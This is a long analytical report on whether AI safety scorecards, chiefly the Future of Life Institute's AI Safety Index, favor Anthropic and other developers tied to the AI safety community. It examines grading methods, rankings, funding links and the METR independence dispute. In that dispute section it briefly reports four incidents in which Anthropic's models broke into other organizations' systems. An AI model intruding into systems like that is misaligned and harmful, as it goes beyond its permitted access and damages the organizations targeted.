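# Claims That AI Safety Scorecards Favor Developers Close to the AI Safety Community

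## The scorecards, their rankings and the charge of favoritism

An AI safety scorecard is a published set of grades comparing how responsibly developers of advanced artificial intelligence work. Raters, the organizations or individuals who produce the scorecards, examine factors such as the tests a company runs before releasing a model, its protections for employees who report problems, and its plans for controlling systems that might exceed human abilities. Raters hope that public comparison will give companies a reason to improve.

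The three main scorecards differ considerably in scope. The best known is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from new technology. *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024) announced the first edition on December 11, 2024, in which a panel of seven outside experts graded six companies. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks, the documents that state which risks a company tests for and what it will do if a threshold is reached. AI Lab Watch, a one-person project by Zach Stein-Perlman, tracks what companies do to avert extreme risks.

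All three raters belong to or are close to the AI safety community, the researchers, nonprofits and funders chiefly concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Many in this community have links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of resources. Critics also place Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in this community. Anthropic has finished first in every edition of the FLI Index, while Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers have usually finished far behind. Critics attribute these rankings more to shared funders, friendships and beliefs than to the companies' conduct.

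### How an FLI grade is made

The procedure determines where bias toward one company could enter and how large it would have to be to affect the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the current procedure.

FLI's staff first choose indicators, the items on which they will collect evidence. The Summer 2026 edition had 37. Of these, 35 came from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover each company's response to major safety incidents and the military use of its models. The indicators are grouped into six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. Some indicators are largely factual, such as whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Others require considerable judgment, such as whether a company's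 strategy for controlling future systems is credible.

The staff also choose the companies. They look at a public leaderboard of model performance and at continued investment in new systems. They include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. For Summer 2026 they chose nine companies.

FLI then collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. It also e-mailed a 35-question survey to the companies on April 20. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The staff arranged this material by company and indicator on grading sheets and sent them to seven reviewers, the outside experts who assign the grades.

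Each reviewer reads the sheet of indicators for a domain and gives each company one letter grade for the whole domain, rather than scoring each indicator. The grades follow the US university scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and so on down to zero for an F. FLI sets no weights within a domain, so a reviewer who considers outside testing vital and bug bounties trivial can grade accordingly. The standard is meant to be absolute, so in principle every company could earn an A, or an F. Reviewers grade the domains that match their expertise and may skip others. FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores into an overall score. It does not publish individual reviewers' grades.

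In Summer 2026, for example, Anthropic's domain grades were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, in the order listed above. The nominal values of those letters (2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3) average 2.55. The published score is slightly higher, at 2.66, because each letter marks the bottom of a range and the true domain averages lie somewhat above it. The same convention means that a trivial change in score can lower a grade, as when OpenAI went from a C+ to a C between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

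The domains are weighted equally, so Information Sharing, with ten indicators, counts as much as Existential Safety, with four. A full letter in any one domain moves the overall score by a sixth of a point, which matters much more in the middle of the table than at the top. In Winter 2025 the companies in fourth to eighth place finished within 0.19 points of one another, so a gain of slightly more than one letter in one domain would have lifted Alibaba Cloud from last place to fourth.

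Anthropic beat OpenAI by 0.38 points in Summer 2026. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, a single friendly reviewer would have had to inflate Anthropic's grade by about 2.7 points in every domain to produce that lead, enough to turn a D+ into something close to an A. With four reviewers per domain, the minimum in the first edition according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the figure falls to about 1.5 points. One partisan reviewer is therefore a poor explanation for Anthropic's first place. A mild preference shared by the whole panel is a much better one, because 0.38 points is little more than a single grade step, such as from a C+ to a B-. Anthropic's leads over companies in the lower half of the table were much larger, at 1.34 points over Meta and 2.01 over xAI. For favoritism to account for all of that, every reviewer would have had to favor Anthropic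 by between one and two full letter grades in every domain.

The panel has been fairly stable, which makes a shared preference easier to imagine. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode, have graded all four editions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chooses the reviewers and states that it looks for expertise and the absence of conflicts of interest, but it concedes in its account of the Index's limits that "panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments." Staff who favored one company could also help it before the reviewers grade, through the choice of indicators or of the evidence that goes on the sheets, and averaging seven reviewers' grades would not remove that effect.

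### Scores and ranks in four editions

The figures below come from FLI's tables in *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025), and the 2024 and Summer 2026 editions already named. Each cell gives the rank, then the score and letter grade. A dash means FLI did not grade the company in that edition.

| Developer | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
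|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st: 2.13 (C) | 1st: 2.64 (C+) | 1st: 2.67 (C+) | 1st: 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 3rd: 1.32 (D+) | 2nd: 2.10 (C) | 2nd: 2.31 (C+) | 2nd: 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2nd: 1.55 (D+) | 3rd: 1.76 (C-) | 3rd: 2.08 (C) | 3rd: 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 6th: 0.65 (F) | 5th: 1.06 (D) | 6th: 1.10 (D) | 4th: 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 4th: 1.11 (D) | 6th: 0.62 (F) | 5th: 1.12 (D) | 5th: 0.88 (D-) |
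| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 8th: 0.98 (D-) | 6th: 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 5th: 0.75 (D-) | 4th: 1.23 (D) | 4th: 1.17 (D) | 7th: 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 7th: 0.37 (F) | 7th: 1.02 (D) | 8th: 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 9th: 0.33 (F) |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

News coverage is a less reliable guide to the lower ranks. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated AFP story, put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth in Summer 2026. FLI's table has them the other way round. The story also contradicts itself by elsewhere placing xAI seventh, "just ahead of" DeepSeek. The error matters in a dispute about how raters treat Chinese companies because it moves Z.ai, the best-placed Chinese developer, to the bottom of the Chinese group. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) agrees with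 FLI's table on how Meta and xAI moved and on the three failing grades.

The Summer 2026 Index remains the latest edition. The Future of Life Institute's home page links to it as the current Index and lists no Winter 2026 edition.

Comparisons across the columns need care because the indicators and the panel changed between editions. Between Summer and Winter 2025, Z.ai gained 0.50 points and DeepSeek 0.65. The winter edition included a section on the Chinese regulatory context, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, had joined the panel. Both scores fell again in Summer 2026, DeepSeek's by more than half a point, although Zeng was still a reviewer and the sheets still included the regulatory section. The winter gains therefore do not show that a better-informed panel had corrected an earlier prejudice. Changes of that size may come from new conduct,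 new evidence, new indicators or new reviewers, and the published averages are not enough to separate these causes.

### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI scores each safety framework as a percentage under four headings: identifying risks, analyzing them and setting thresholds, treating them, and governing the whole process. In July 2025 it rated twelve companies. The newsletter of the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic came first and OpenAI second, and that SaferAI considered risk management weak or very weak at all twelve. The percentages were 35 for Anthropic, 33 for OpenAI, 22 for Meta, 20 for Google DeepMind and 18 for xAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than they had in SaferAI's first round in October 2024.

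In an assessment that SaferAI researchers revised in March 2026, scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted every leading practice already in use at one of its peers, so even Anthropic scored well below what the industry had shown to be workable. These percentages predate SaferAI's July 2026 ratings update.

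SaferAI's ranking matches FLI's at the very top but differs just below. SaferAI scored Meta only two points above Google DeepMind, at a time when FLI had Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Anthropic also led OpenAI by only two points out of a hundred in SaferAI's ratings.

AI Lab Watch is less relevant to the companies' current ranking because Stein-Perlman last updated it on September 15, 2025. Its assessments predate everything the companies did in 2026, including the safety framework changes that FLI's reviewers criticized that summer.

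The FLI Index draws on the other two scorecards, so the three are not independent. Its Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and in the Summer 2025 edition SaferAI also did the analysis for that domain. For Existential Safety, FLI relies on AI Lab Watch's record of the technical safety research each company has published, and adds newer work and companies that AI Lab Watch did not cover. In Summer 2026, FLI's own reviewers did all the scoring, so the overlap was limited to the material they read. Still, two of the six domains rest partly on material from the other two raters, which makes agreement among the three scorecards weaker evidence than it looks. If SaferAI's choice of questions favored Anthropic, some of that advantage would carry over to the FLI Index.

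### Where the pattern holds and where it breaks

The alleged pattern holds at the top of the rankings. Anthropic has ranked first in all four editions of the FLI Index, and the same three companies have always taken the top three places. No Chinese developer has finished higher than fourth. The gap between third and fourth place was 0.21 points in December 2024, grew to 0.91 a year later, and stood at 0.69 in Summer 2026.

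Below the top three, the order has shifted too much to match a fixed list of friends and outsiders. Zhipu AI came fourth in the first edition with 1.11 points, ahead of two American companies, xAI (0.75) and Meta (0.65). The survey penalty does not explain Zhipu's lead over either company. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took one grade step in one domain from companies that did not engage with its survey questions, which is worth about 0.05 to 0.07 points overall. That is far less than Zhipu's lead over Meta, and xAI avoided the penalty because it and Zhipu were the two companies that answered. FLI also considered a bonus of a third of a point for companies with small staffs or weaker models and found that it would not have changed the order.

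The survey responses also fit poorly with the charge of favoritism. In that first edition, the companies that answered were the ones that critics describe as outsiders. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed FLI to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project.

By Summer 2026 Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta gained 0.22 points and xAI lost 0.52, so the two changes differed more in score than in rank. Meta's new score would also have placed it fourth in Winter 2025, so its rise did not depend on xAI's decline. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud now rank above an American competitor. Three companies received failing grades, one each from the United States, China and Europe. The French developer Mistral came last in its first appearance.

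Anthropic's lead over the runner-up in the Index has shrunk from 0.58 points to 0.38 since 2024, and OpenAI now leads in Risk Assessment. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic for weakening its earlier commitment to pause development and for what they called "questionable military engagements." A panel trying to protect the company would probably not have published these criticisms. But Anthropic's overall score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66 in the edition that contained them, and a suspicious reader could take this as a sign that criticism does not lower a favored company's score. Deciding between these interpretations would require knowing what else the reviewers credited to Anthropic in the same period.

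### Who accuses the scorecards, and of what

Some public objections to the FLI Index are narrower than the charge of favoritism and do not claim that friendship or funding influenced the grades. Mistral, asked about its last place, told AFP that the Index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, which is a complaint about criteria. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, found it contradictory that the company at the top of a safety ranking was also facing questions about whether its technology had helped to target a girls' school in Iran. That is a complaint about what "safety" covers.

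Critics have made louder accusations of closeness against METR, a research nonprofit that tests models and investigates companies but does not rank them, so conclusions about its independence do not automatically apply to the scorecards. FLI drew on METR's publications when it designed the Safety Frameworks section of the first Index, but using them to structure a questionnaire does not give METR control over the grades. The case for favoritism in the scorecards themselves is largely an inference from the facts that raters and some developers know one another and that those developers tend to score well.

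### What counts as favoritism

The inference needs a definition before anyone can test it. Favoritism is a difference in grade that would remain if two developers had behaved identically. Suppose that G(b, A) stands for the grade that reviewers give to behavior b when they know that developer A is responsible for it. The gap between developers A and B on a scorecard then splits into two parts:

G(b_A, A) − G(b_B, B) = [G(b_A, A) − G(b_B, A)] + [G(b_B, A) − G(b_B, B)]

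The left-hand bracket is the part of the gap due to conduct, because it compares what A did with what B did under the same name. The right-hand bracket is the part due to favoritism, because only the name changes. A scorecard publishes only the sum of the two, so Anthropic's lead of 2.01 points over xAI in Summer 2026 could consist entirely of conduct, or of about 1.5 points of conduct and half a point of favoritism.

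For this reason, a lopsided ranking does not by itself show favoritism. An even ranking would not rule it out either, since a favored company that had behaved worse than its rivals might end up level with them. Low grades for every company are also weak evidence against favoritism, because raters can be harsh to everyone and still be slightly less harsh to a company they favor. FLI's reviewers have never given Anthropic more than a C+ overall, and in public they are scathing about the whole industry.

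The pattern that critics point to would be likely even without favoritism. People who worry about catastrophic risk are likely to know others who share the worry, and a company they run is likely to do more of what a catastrophic-risk scorecard checks. Companies close to the safety community would then tend to get good grades even if reviewers didn't know which company they were grading, so honest grading would produce the same correlation as favoritism.

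In the first edition, three of the six companies, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI, had published no safety framework by late 2024, and each scored 0.35 in that domain. Reviewers could see the names, but they gave an American social media company, Musk's start-up and a Chinese developer the same score when nothing in their behavior distinguished them. This is modest evidence in the panel's favor, because none of the three belongs to the group that the raters supposedly protect. Among the companies that did have frameworks, Anthropic scored 1.67, OpenAI 0.90 and Google DeepMind 0.80. The reviewers explained that Anthropic's document was the most comprehensive and gave more guidance on implementation. That may well be right, but it is a judgment about quality, which a preference for Anthropic could have influenced.

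"Behavior" in the definition has to include disclosure. If two companies take identical precautions but only one publishes them, that company will score higher. FLI admits that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The gap may be an unfair measure of the silent company's safety, but it is not favoritism, because that company could have closed it by publishing.

### Money, networks and beliefs

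Critics tend to run together three different accounts of how closeness could affect a grade, and the accounts lead to different expectations.

According to the money account, raters go easy on developers that share their funders, or whose success would benefit the raters or their funders financially. If so, a developer should get better grades from raters who share its backers than from raters who do not, and its advantage should shrink when the financial link ends. On this account, a company would not get better grades merely for talking about catastrophic risk. A shared funder might explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in Summer 2025, unless the money reaches those companies too.

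According to the network account, reviewers read ambiguous documents more generously when they have friends, former colleagues, housemates or spouses at a company, even if nobody gains financially. This generosity should vary with whom each reviewer knows, and it should affect domains that depend on judgment more than items such as benchmark results, which leave little to interpret. The Summer 2026 grades offer mixed support. Anthropic's widest lead over OpenAI, a B to a C, was in Governance and Accountability, which leaves plenty of room for interpretation. But both companies received a D+ in Existential Safety, which is at least as open to judgment and closer to the community's main concern, so Anthropic had no advantage in the domain where friendship might be expected to matter most.

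According to the belief account, the subtlest of the three, raters and some developers share a picture of what makes AI dangerous, so the indicators reward the practices those developers have adopted: tests for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks, and public statements about extreme risk. This could skew the rankings even if every rater graded honestly. If the account is right, any company that takes up the same practices should gain the same advantage, regardless of its connections, and raters with other priorities should rank the companies differently. Meta's rise to fourth place after it published a fuller framework fits this account better than the other two. So does a caveat about the two Chinese companies that failed in Summer 2025. The Future of Life Institute noted that its Index scores companies on self-governance and information-sharing, norms that are much less prominent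 in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI.

If reviewers apply such criteria evenly, two developers that behave identically will receive identical grades, so the result is not favoritism under the definition above. Critics may still have good reason to object to the criteria, but the remedy would be to use different indicators. Replacing the reviewers or hiding the companies' names from them would change little.

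Shared beliefs can also lead to actual favoritism. A reviewer may be quicker to trust a company's description of its own precautions when its leaders sound as if they take the danger seriously, and may discount the same description from a company whose leaders scoff at the danger. FLI says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. FLI applies this assumption to all nine companies, but each reviewer decides how much weight to give a claim, and the individual grades that might reveal a difference in trust are confidential.

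## Financial and personal ties between raters and developers

The money and network explanations both depend on actual links between people, and many such links are publicly documented. A few connect a rater directly to a company it grades. But the ties critics cite most often connect Anthropic to effective altruist donors or to METR, and these are linked to the scorecards only indirectly.

### Jaan Tallinn, FLI director and Anthropic investor

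The most direct tie is through Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who co-founded FLI in 2014 and has sat on its board ever since. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. A June 2026 article, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, named him among the early investors who could profit from the company's stock market debut. It is unclear how many shares he holds today, but even a small holding would be worth a great deal. Anthropic's valuation rose from $60 billion in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025) to $965 billion by May 2026.

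The Future of Life Institute (FLI) discloses part of this on its *Finances* page. In the November 2026 version, FLI acknowledges that Tallinn has given it money and takes part in its decisions as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other four. In the June version, FLI wrote that donors did not influence its positions, "with the exception of" Tallinn. FLI does not mention his investment in Anthropic, a company it grades, in either version.

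Tallinn could affect the grades, but the chance is remote. The other directors are Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna and Anthony Aguirre, who is also FLI's chief executive. The board oversees the staff who prepare the Index, but FLI's description of the procedure gives it no role in gathering evidence or grading. For Tallinn's shares to raise Anthropic's score, he would have to influence the staff, or they would have to anticipate his wishes, and the effect would then have to survive the judgment of seven outsiders.

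Tallinn could also influence the Index through the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose benchmark results supply one of the nine indicators in the Index's Current Harms domain. He sits on the center's board, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a speaker biography from a Singaporean AI conference. This tie matters less than his seat at FLI because it is harder to tilt a benchmark toward one developer than to read a policy document generously.

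The same biography lists Tallinn as a former investor director of DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a decade before the first Index, so he has no obvious financial reason to want Google DeepMind to do well now. Krakovna, who has worked at Google DeepMind as a safety researcher, is a more recent link. A critic could fairly point out that FLI's board has connections to two of the three companies that always rank in the top three. But OpenAI took second place from Google DeepMind in Summer 2025, and neither director has a comparable known link to OpenAI.

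### Where FLI's money comes from

Elon Musk's connection to FLI is older than Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, and if such ties raised scores, it would favor Musk's company, xAI, over Anthropic. Shortly after FLI was founded, Musk funded its first program of academic grants in AI safety, giving $10 million according to news reports in January 2015. *Future of Life Institute*, a critical profile by InfluenceWatch, which tracks the funding of advocacy groups, lists the Musk Foundation among FLI's past donors. An archived profile from March 2022, also titled *Future of Life Institute*, still listed Musk on FLI's board of advisers.

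Musk, a founding donor to FLI, started xAI in 2023, and the company received an F in Summer 2026. The grade is limited evidence against favoritism, because the gift came eight years before xAI existed, Musk is not on FLI's board of directors, and FLI now states that it takes no money from Anthropic, from "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" or from any other AI company. It shows that an old donation did not protect a company later, but is little help in judging whether a director who may still own shares affects the grades.

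FLI's ban covers companies but not the people who own them. METR's rule is somewhat stricter because METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and donations made at their direction. As stated, neither rule excludes an outside investor such as Tallinn.

FLI says its largest donor "by far" is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 he gave FLI Shiba Inu cryptocurrency tokens with a nominal value of $665.8 million. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that the tokens eventually brought in about $500 million, though Buterin had expected FLI to get no more than $10–25 million. The gift came without conditions and created FLI's endowment.

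Buterin, FLI's biggest donor, has no known stake in any of the nine companies in the Index. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires* reports that he publicly distanced himself from FLI on March 13, 2026, objecting that it had moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. The dispute suggests that FLI may not make a habit of pleasing donors, although Buterin had little leverage because he had already given the money unconditionally.

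The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) accounts allow a partial check on its statement that it covers its expenses from Buterin's donation. Its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 list contributions of $4,874,714, of which $4,250,000 arrived as investments rather than cash. The remaining $624,714 is exactly the income that InfluenceWatch says FLI claimed for the year, $600,000 of it from one individual. InfluenceWatch adds that Buterin's donation covered the rest of the deficit. In 2024, contributions were $21,136,620, including $21,050,000 in investments. The remaining $86,620 is close to the $85,000 that FLI reported from individual and new donors.

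The large transfers of investments therefore look like withdrawals from the Buterin endowment, probably through a related organization that holds it, rather than new gifts. FLI had net assets of only $5.1 million at the end of 2024, far too little to include the endowment. This is an inference, because the financial statements do not identify who transferred the investments. But FLI sold $18.6 million of investments during 2024, which would have been difficult if it had received shares in a private company such as Anthropic.

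If the inference is right, all other donors together, including Tallinn, supplied about 0.4% of FLI's contributions in 2024, so FLI's staff had little reason to fear losing his donations that year. The concern about Tallinn is therefore his vote on the board and his standing as a founder.

FLI has also received money from philanthropists close to Anthropic. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was another early Anthropic investor. That is about 4% of the $46.2 million FLI spent in 2025 alone. FLI denies in its *Frequently asked questions* that it is affiliated with effective altruism. This is compatible with having taken effective altruist money in the past, and the funding is better evidence of possible influence than the label is.

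FLI campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Anthropic is one of the companies building toward such systems, so if the campaign succeeded, the Anthropic shares held by Tallinn, an FLI director, would probably lose much of their value. FLI's heavy spending on the campaign is difficult to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge, that FLI is run for the benefit of his portfolio. It fits much better with the explanation that raters favor developers who share their beliefs, since people who oppose the whole race may still think better of the competitor that shares their fears.

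### The reviewers, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

The Future of Life Institute's published biographies of its seven Summer 2026 reviewers list no jobs at any of the nine companies, which is consistent with its claim to have avoided conflicts of interest. Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Krueger founded an organization called Evitable and was a founding research director at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. He and Maharaj both belong to Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Sharon Li is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Zeng teaches at Renmin University of China and runs his Beijing institute, and Revanur still leads Encode. The newest member, Robert Trager, directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and leads work on international governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

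These affiliations are only part of what a conflict check needs. FLI does not list the reviewers' research grants, shareholdings, consulting fees or close relatives in the industry. Its biography of Trager says he regularly advises "government and industry leaders" but does not name the companies. A university post does not rule out a conflict either, because philanthropists who invest in AI companies also fund academic research on AI risk.

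FLI asks companies to disclose more about their ties to outside evaluators than it publishes about its own review panel. For Summer 2026, it revised two survey questions so that each company had to describe its relationship with every outside evaluator, including financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence. If FLI published the same three items for each of its reviewers, readers could judge for themselves whether the panel is free of conflicts.

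FLI gave $26.7 million to charitable organizations in 2025, so a reviewer whose institution hoped for a grant would also have a reason to stay on good terms with FLI. This could help Anthropic only if reviewers believed that FLI wanted Anthropic to rank first.

Less is known about the other two raters. This report has no record of a shareholding, grant or family link between a rated developer and either SaferAI or Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch. Both work in a field where Tallinn and Coefficient Giving are major funders, so an indirect link through one of them would be unsurprising. Without the raters' donor lists, however, that is a guess and should not count as evidence against either rater.

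The table shows ties between raters and developers. A dash means that no direct tie is documented, though one may exist.

| Rater | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | xAI | Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Director Tallinn led the 2021 funding round; present holding unclear | Tallinn was an investor director, before 2014; director Krakovna has worked there | – | Musk funded FLI's first grants in 2015 and was an adviser in 2022 | – |
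| FLI's seven reviewers | – | – | – | – | – |
| SaferAI | – | – | – | – | – |
| AI Lab Watch | – | – | – | – | – |

The reviewers' row is based only on career biographies, so its dashes are the least reliable. FLI's only tie to Anthropic in the table is also its only tie that could still be worth a large sum to someone.

### Anthropic's ties to effective altruist donors

Much of the suspicion concerns people who have never rated developers themselves. Holden Karnofsky co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, and Fortune reported that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that FLI's reviewers and SaferAI assess. Longterm Wiki, a reference site about the field, reproduces a post saying that he once shared a house with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and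 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. At the time, both men were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. The same post lists Tallinn, Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, historically three of effective altruism's largest funders, as early investors in Anthropic.

OpenAI, the runner-up in the last three editions of the Index, once had much the same ties. In 2017, four years before Anthropic's founding, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Dario Amodei worked there at the time. Both men are now at Anthropic, and the board seat Karnofsky gave up years ago is a weaker tie than his current job and marriage. Still, anyone who infers favoritism from Open Philanthropy's history has to explain why it would benefit Anthropic but not OpenAI.

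### The METR dispute of September 2026

METR's role at Anthropic made these connections publicly controversial. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that developers give "embedded evaluators" access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had just announced an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations' systems.

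Two days later Kevin Bass, who also writes on Substack, published a long post on X that he described as an audit of Anthropic's finances (Bass 2026). He claimed that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into the Good Ventures Foundation, and that the stock had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He also claimed that the foundation provided the overwhelming share of funding for a network that included METR. He concluded that METR could not risk damaging Anthropic, wrote that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," and called for a congressional investigation. The cryptocurrency news site Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* that the post soon had nearly five million views. Protos stated that it had not checked whether the claim was true.

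The evidence supports parts of the claim. Moskovitz confirmed that a foundation holds the shares, replying that they were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Protos noted that Forbes had already reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had transferred Anthropic shares to a nonprofit early in 2025. Forbes did not name the nonprofit but valued the shares at $500 million by November 2025.

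The $7.7 billion figure is less certain. Bass presented it as a minimum, but Forbes later put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would make $7.7 billion the maximum at a valuation of $965 billion.

His claim that the stake makes up a majority of the portfolio is also doubtful. Good Ventures reported assets of $10.1 billion in its latest available tax filing. If that total predates most of the rise in Anthropic's value, adding the full $7.7 billion brings the portfolio to nearly $18 billion, of which the stake would be about 43%. The stake would be a majority only if the rest of the portfolio had shrunk or the $10.1 billion already included the stake at close to its new price. The filing does not show how much of the total was Anthropic stock, because it groups private investments into general categories and does not list Anthropic. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's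 chief executive, added that the shares had not gone to his organization. Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's founding partner, but the two are legally separate.

The foundation's link to METR is the weakest part of the case. METR names more than a dozen funders, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. However, METR says it has many other supporters, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's can make the original donor hard to trace. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in funding for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. That was before METR became independent in 2023 and before Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares.

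Bass's similar claim about journalism has better support. Coefficient Giving lists $3.7 million in direct awards to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says donors do not control its reporting.

Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 award from Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The award consisted of $120,000 plus $428,000 in matching pledges. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised $71 million in six months. Tallinn's $548,000 would be less than 1% of that sum.

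The claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll is false if taken literally. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it does accept free access to their models and "significant free tokens," which is usage it would otherwise have to pay for. The companies could withdraw this benefit, and METR would find it difficult to do its work without access. This looks like a more plausible source of pressure than Moskovitz's foundation, and it applies to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic.

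The *New York Post* also published an account of personal ties. According to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile commentary, the newspaper reported that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, then run by Christiano, Dario Amodei's former housemate and OpenAI colleague. The newspaper also reported that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had been close to effective altruism at college, and that its chief scientist and several other staff came from the University of Oxford. Having shared a house is a meaningful tie, but a degree from Oxford is hardly evidence of one. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, a more neutral account in Spanish, adds that METR employs former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as of Anthropic. Barnes came from DeepMind and OpenAI.

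METR had disclosed its closest personal tie to Anthropic long before the dispute, so the tie was already public when Bass and the *Post* raised it. METR's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, which was online in November 2024, listed him as an unpaid adviser and noted his marriage to Anthropic's president and a financial link. It is still fair to ask whether disclosure is enough, particularly since Karnofsky went to work for Anthropic two months later.

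METR's conduct after September offers a little evidence about its independence. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. On November 5, while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, METR released findings from a separate project with the company. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier.

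That finding was awkward for Anthropic but perhaps did it no financial harm, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may welcome faster progress. A finding that threatened the share sale would have been a better test of METR's independence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) also reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates.

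### How far the dispute reaches the scorecards

No one at METR sits on FLI's panel, but METR's work can affect the Index's Risk Assessment grades. Two of the six indicators in that domain are whether independent experts review a company's safety evaluations and whether outsiders can test a model before release. If reviewers credit Anthropic for giving METR access, and METR is not truly independent, some of that credit is undeserved.

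The possible effect is small. Even if reviewers had overrated Anthropic by a full letter grade in Risk Assessment because of METR, correcting the grade would lower its overall score by about 0.17 points, less than half its lead over OpenAI in Summer 2026. OpenAI, the leader in that domain, has also worked with METR, so it would lose points too if FLI's reviewers discounted METR's assessments for every company.

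### Donated shares and public trust

Bass's argument required METR to depend on a particular block of stock, but a later critique does not. On November 28, 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, responded to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that had called on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman argued that these organizations are part of a single structure in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support the evaluators, and staff move among all three.

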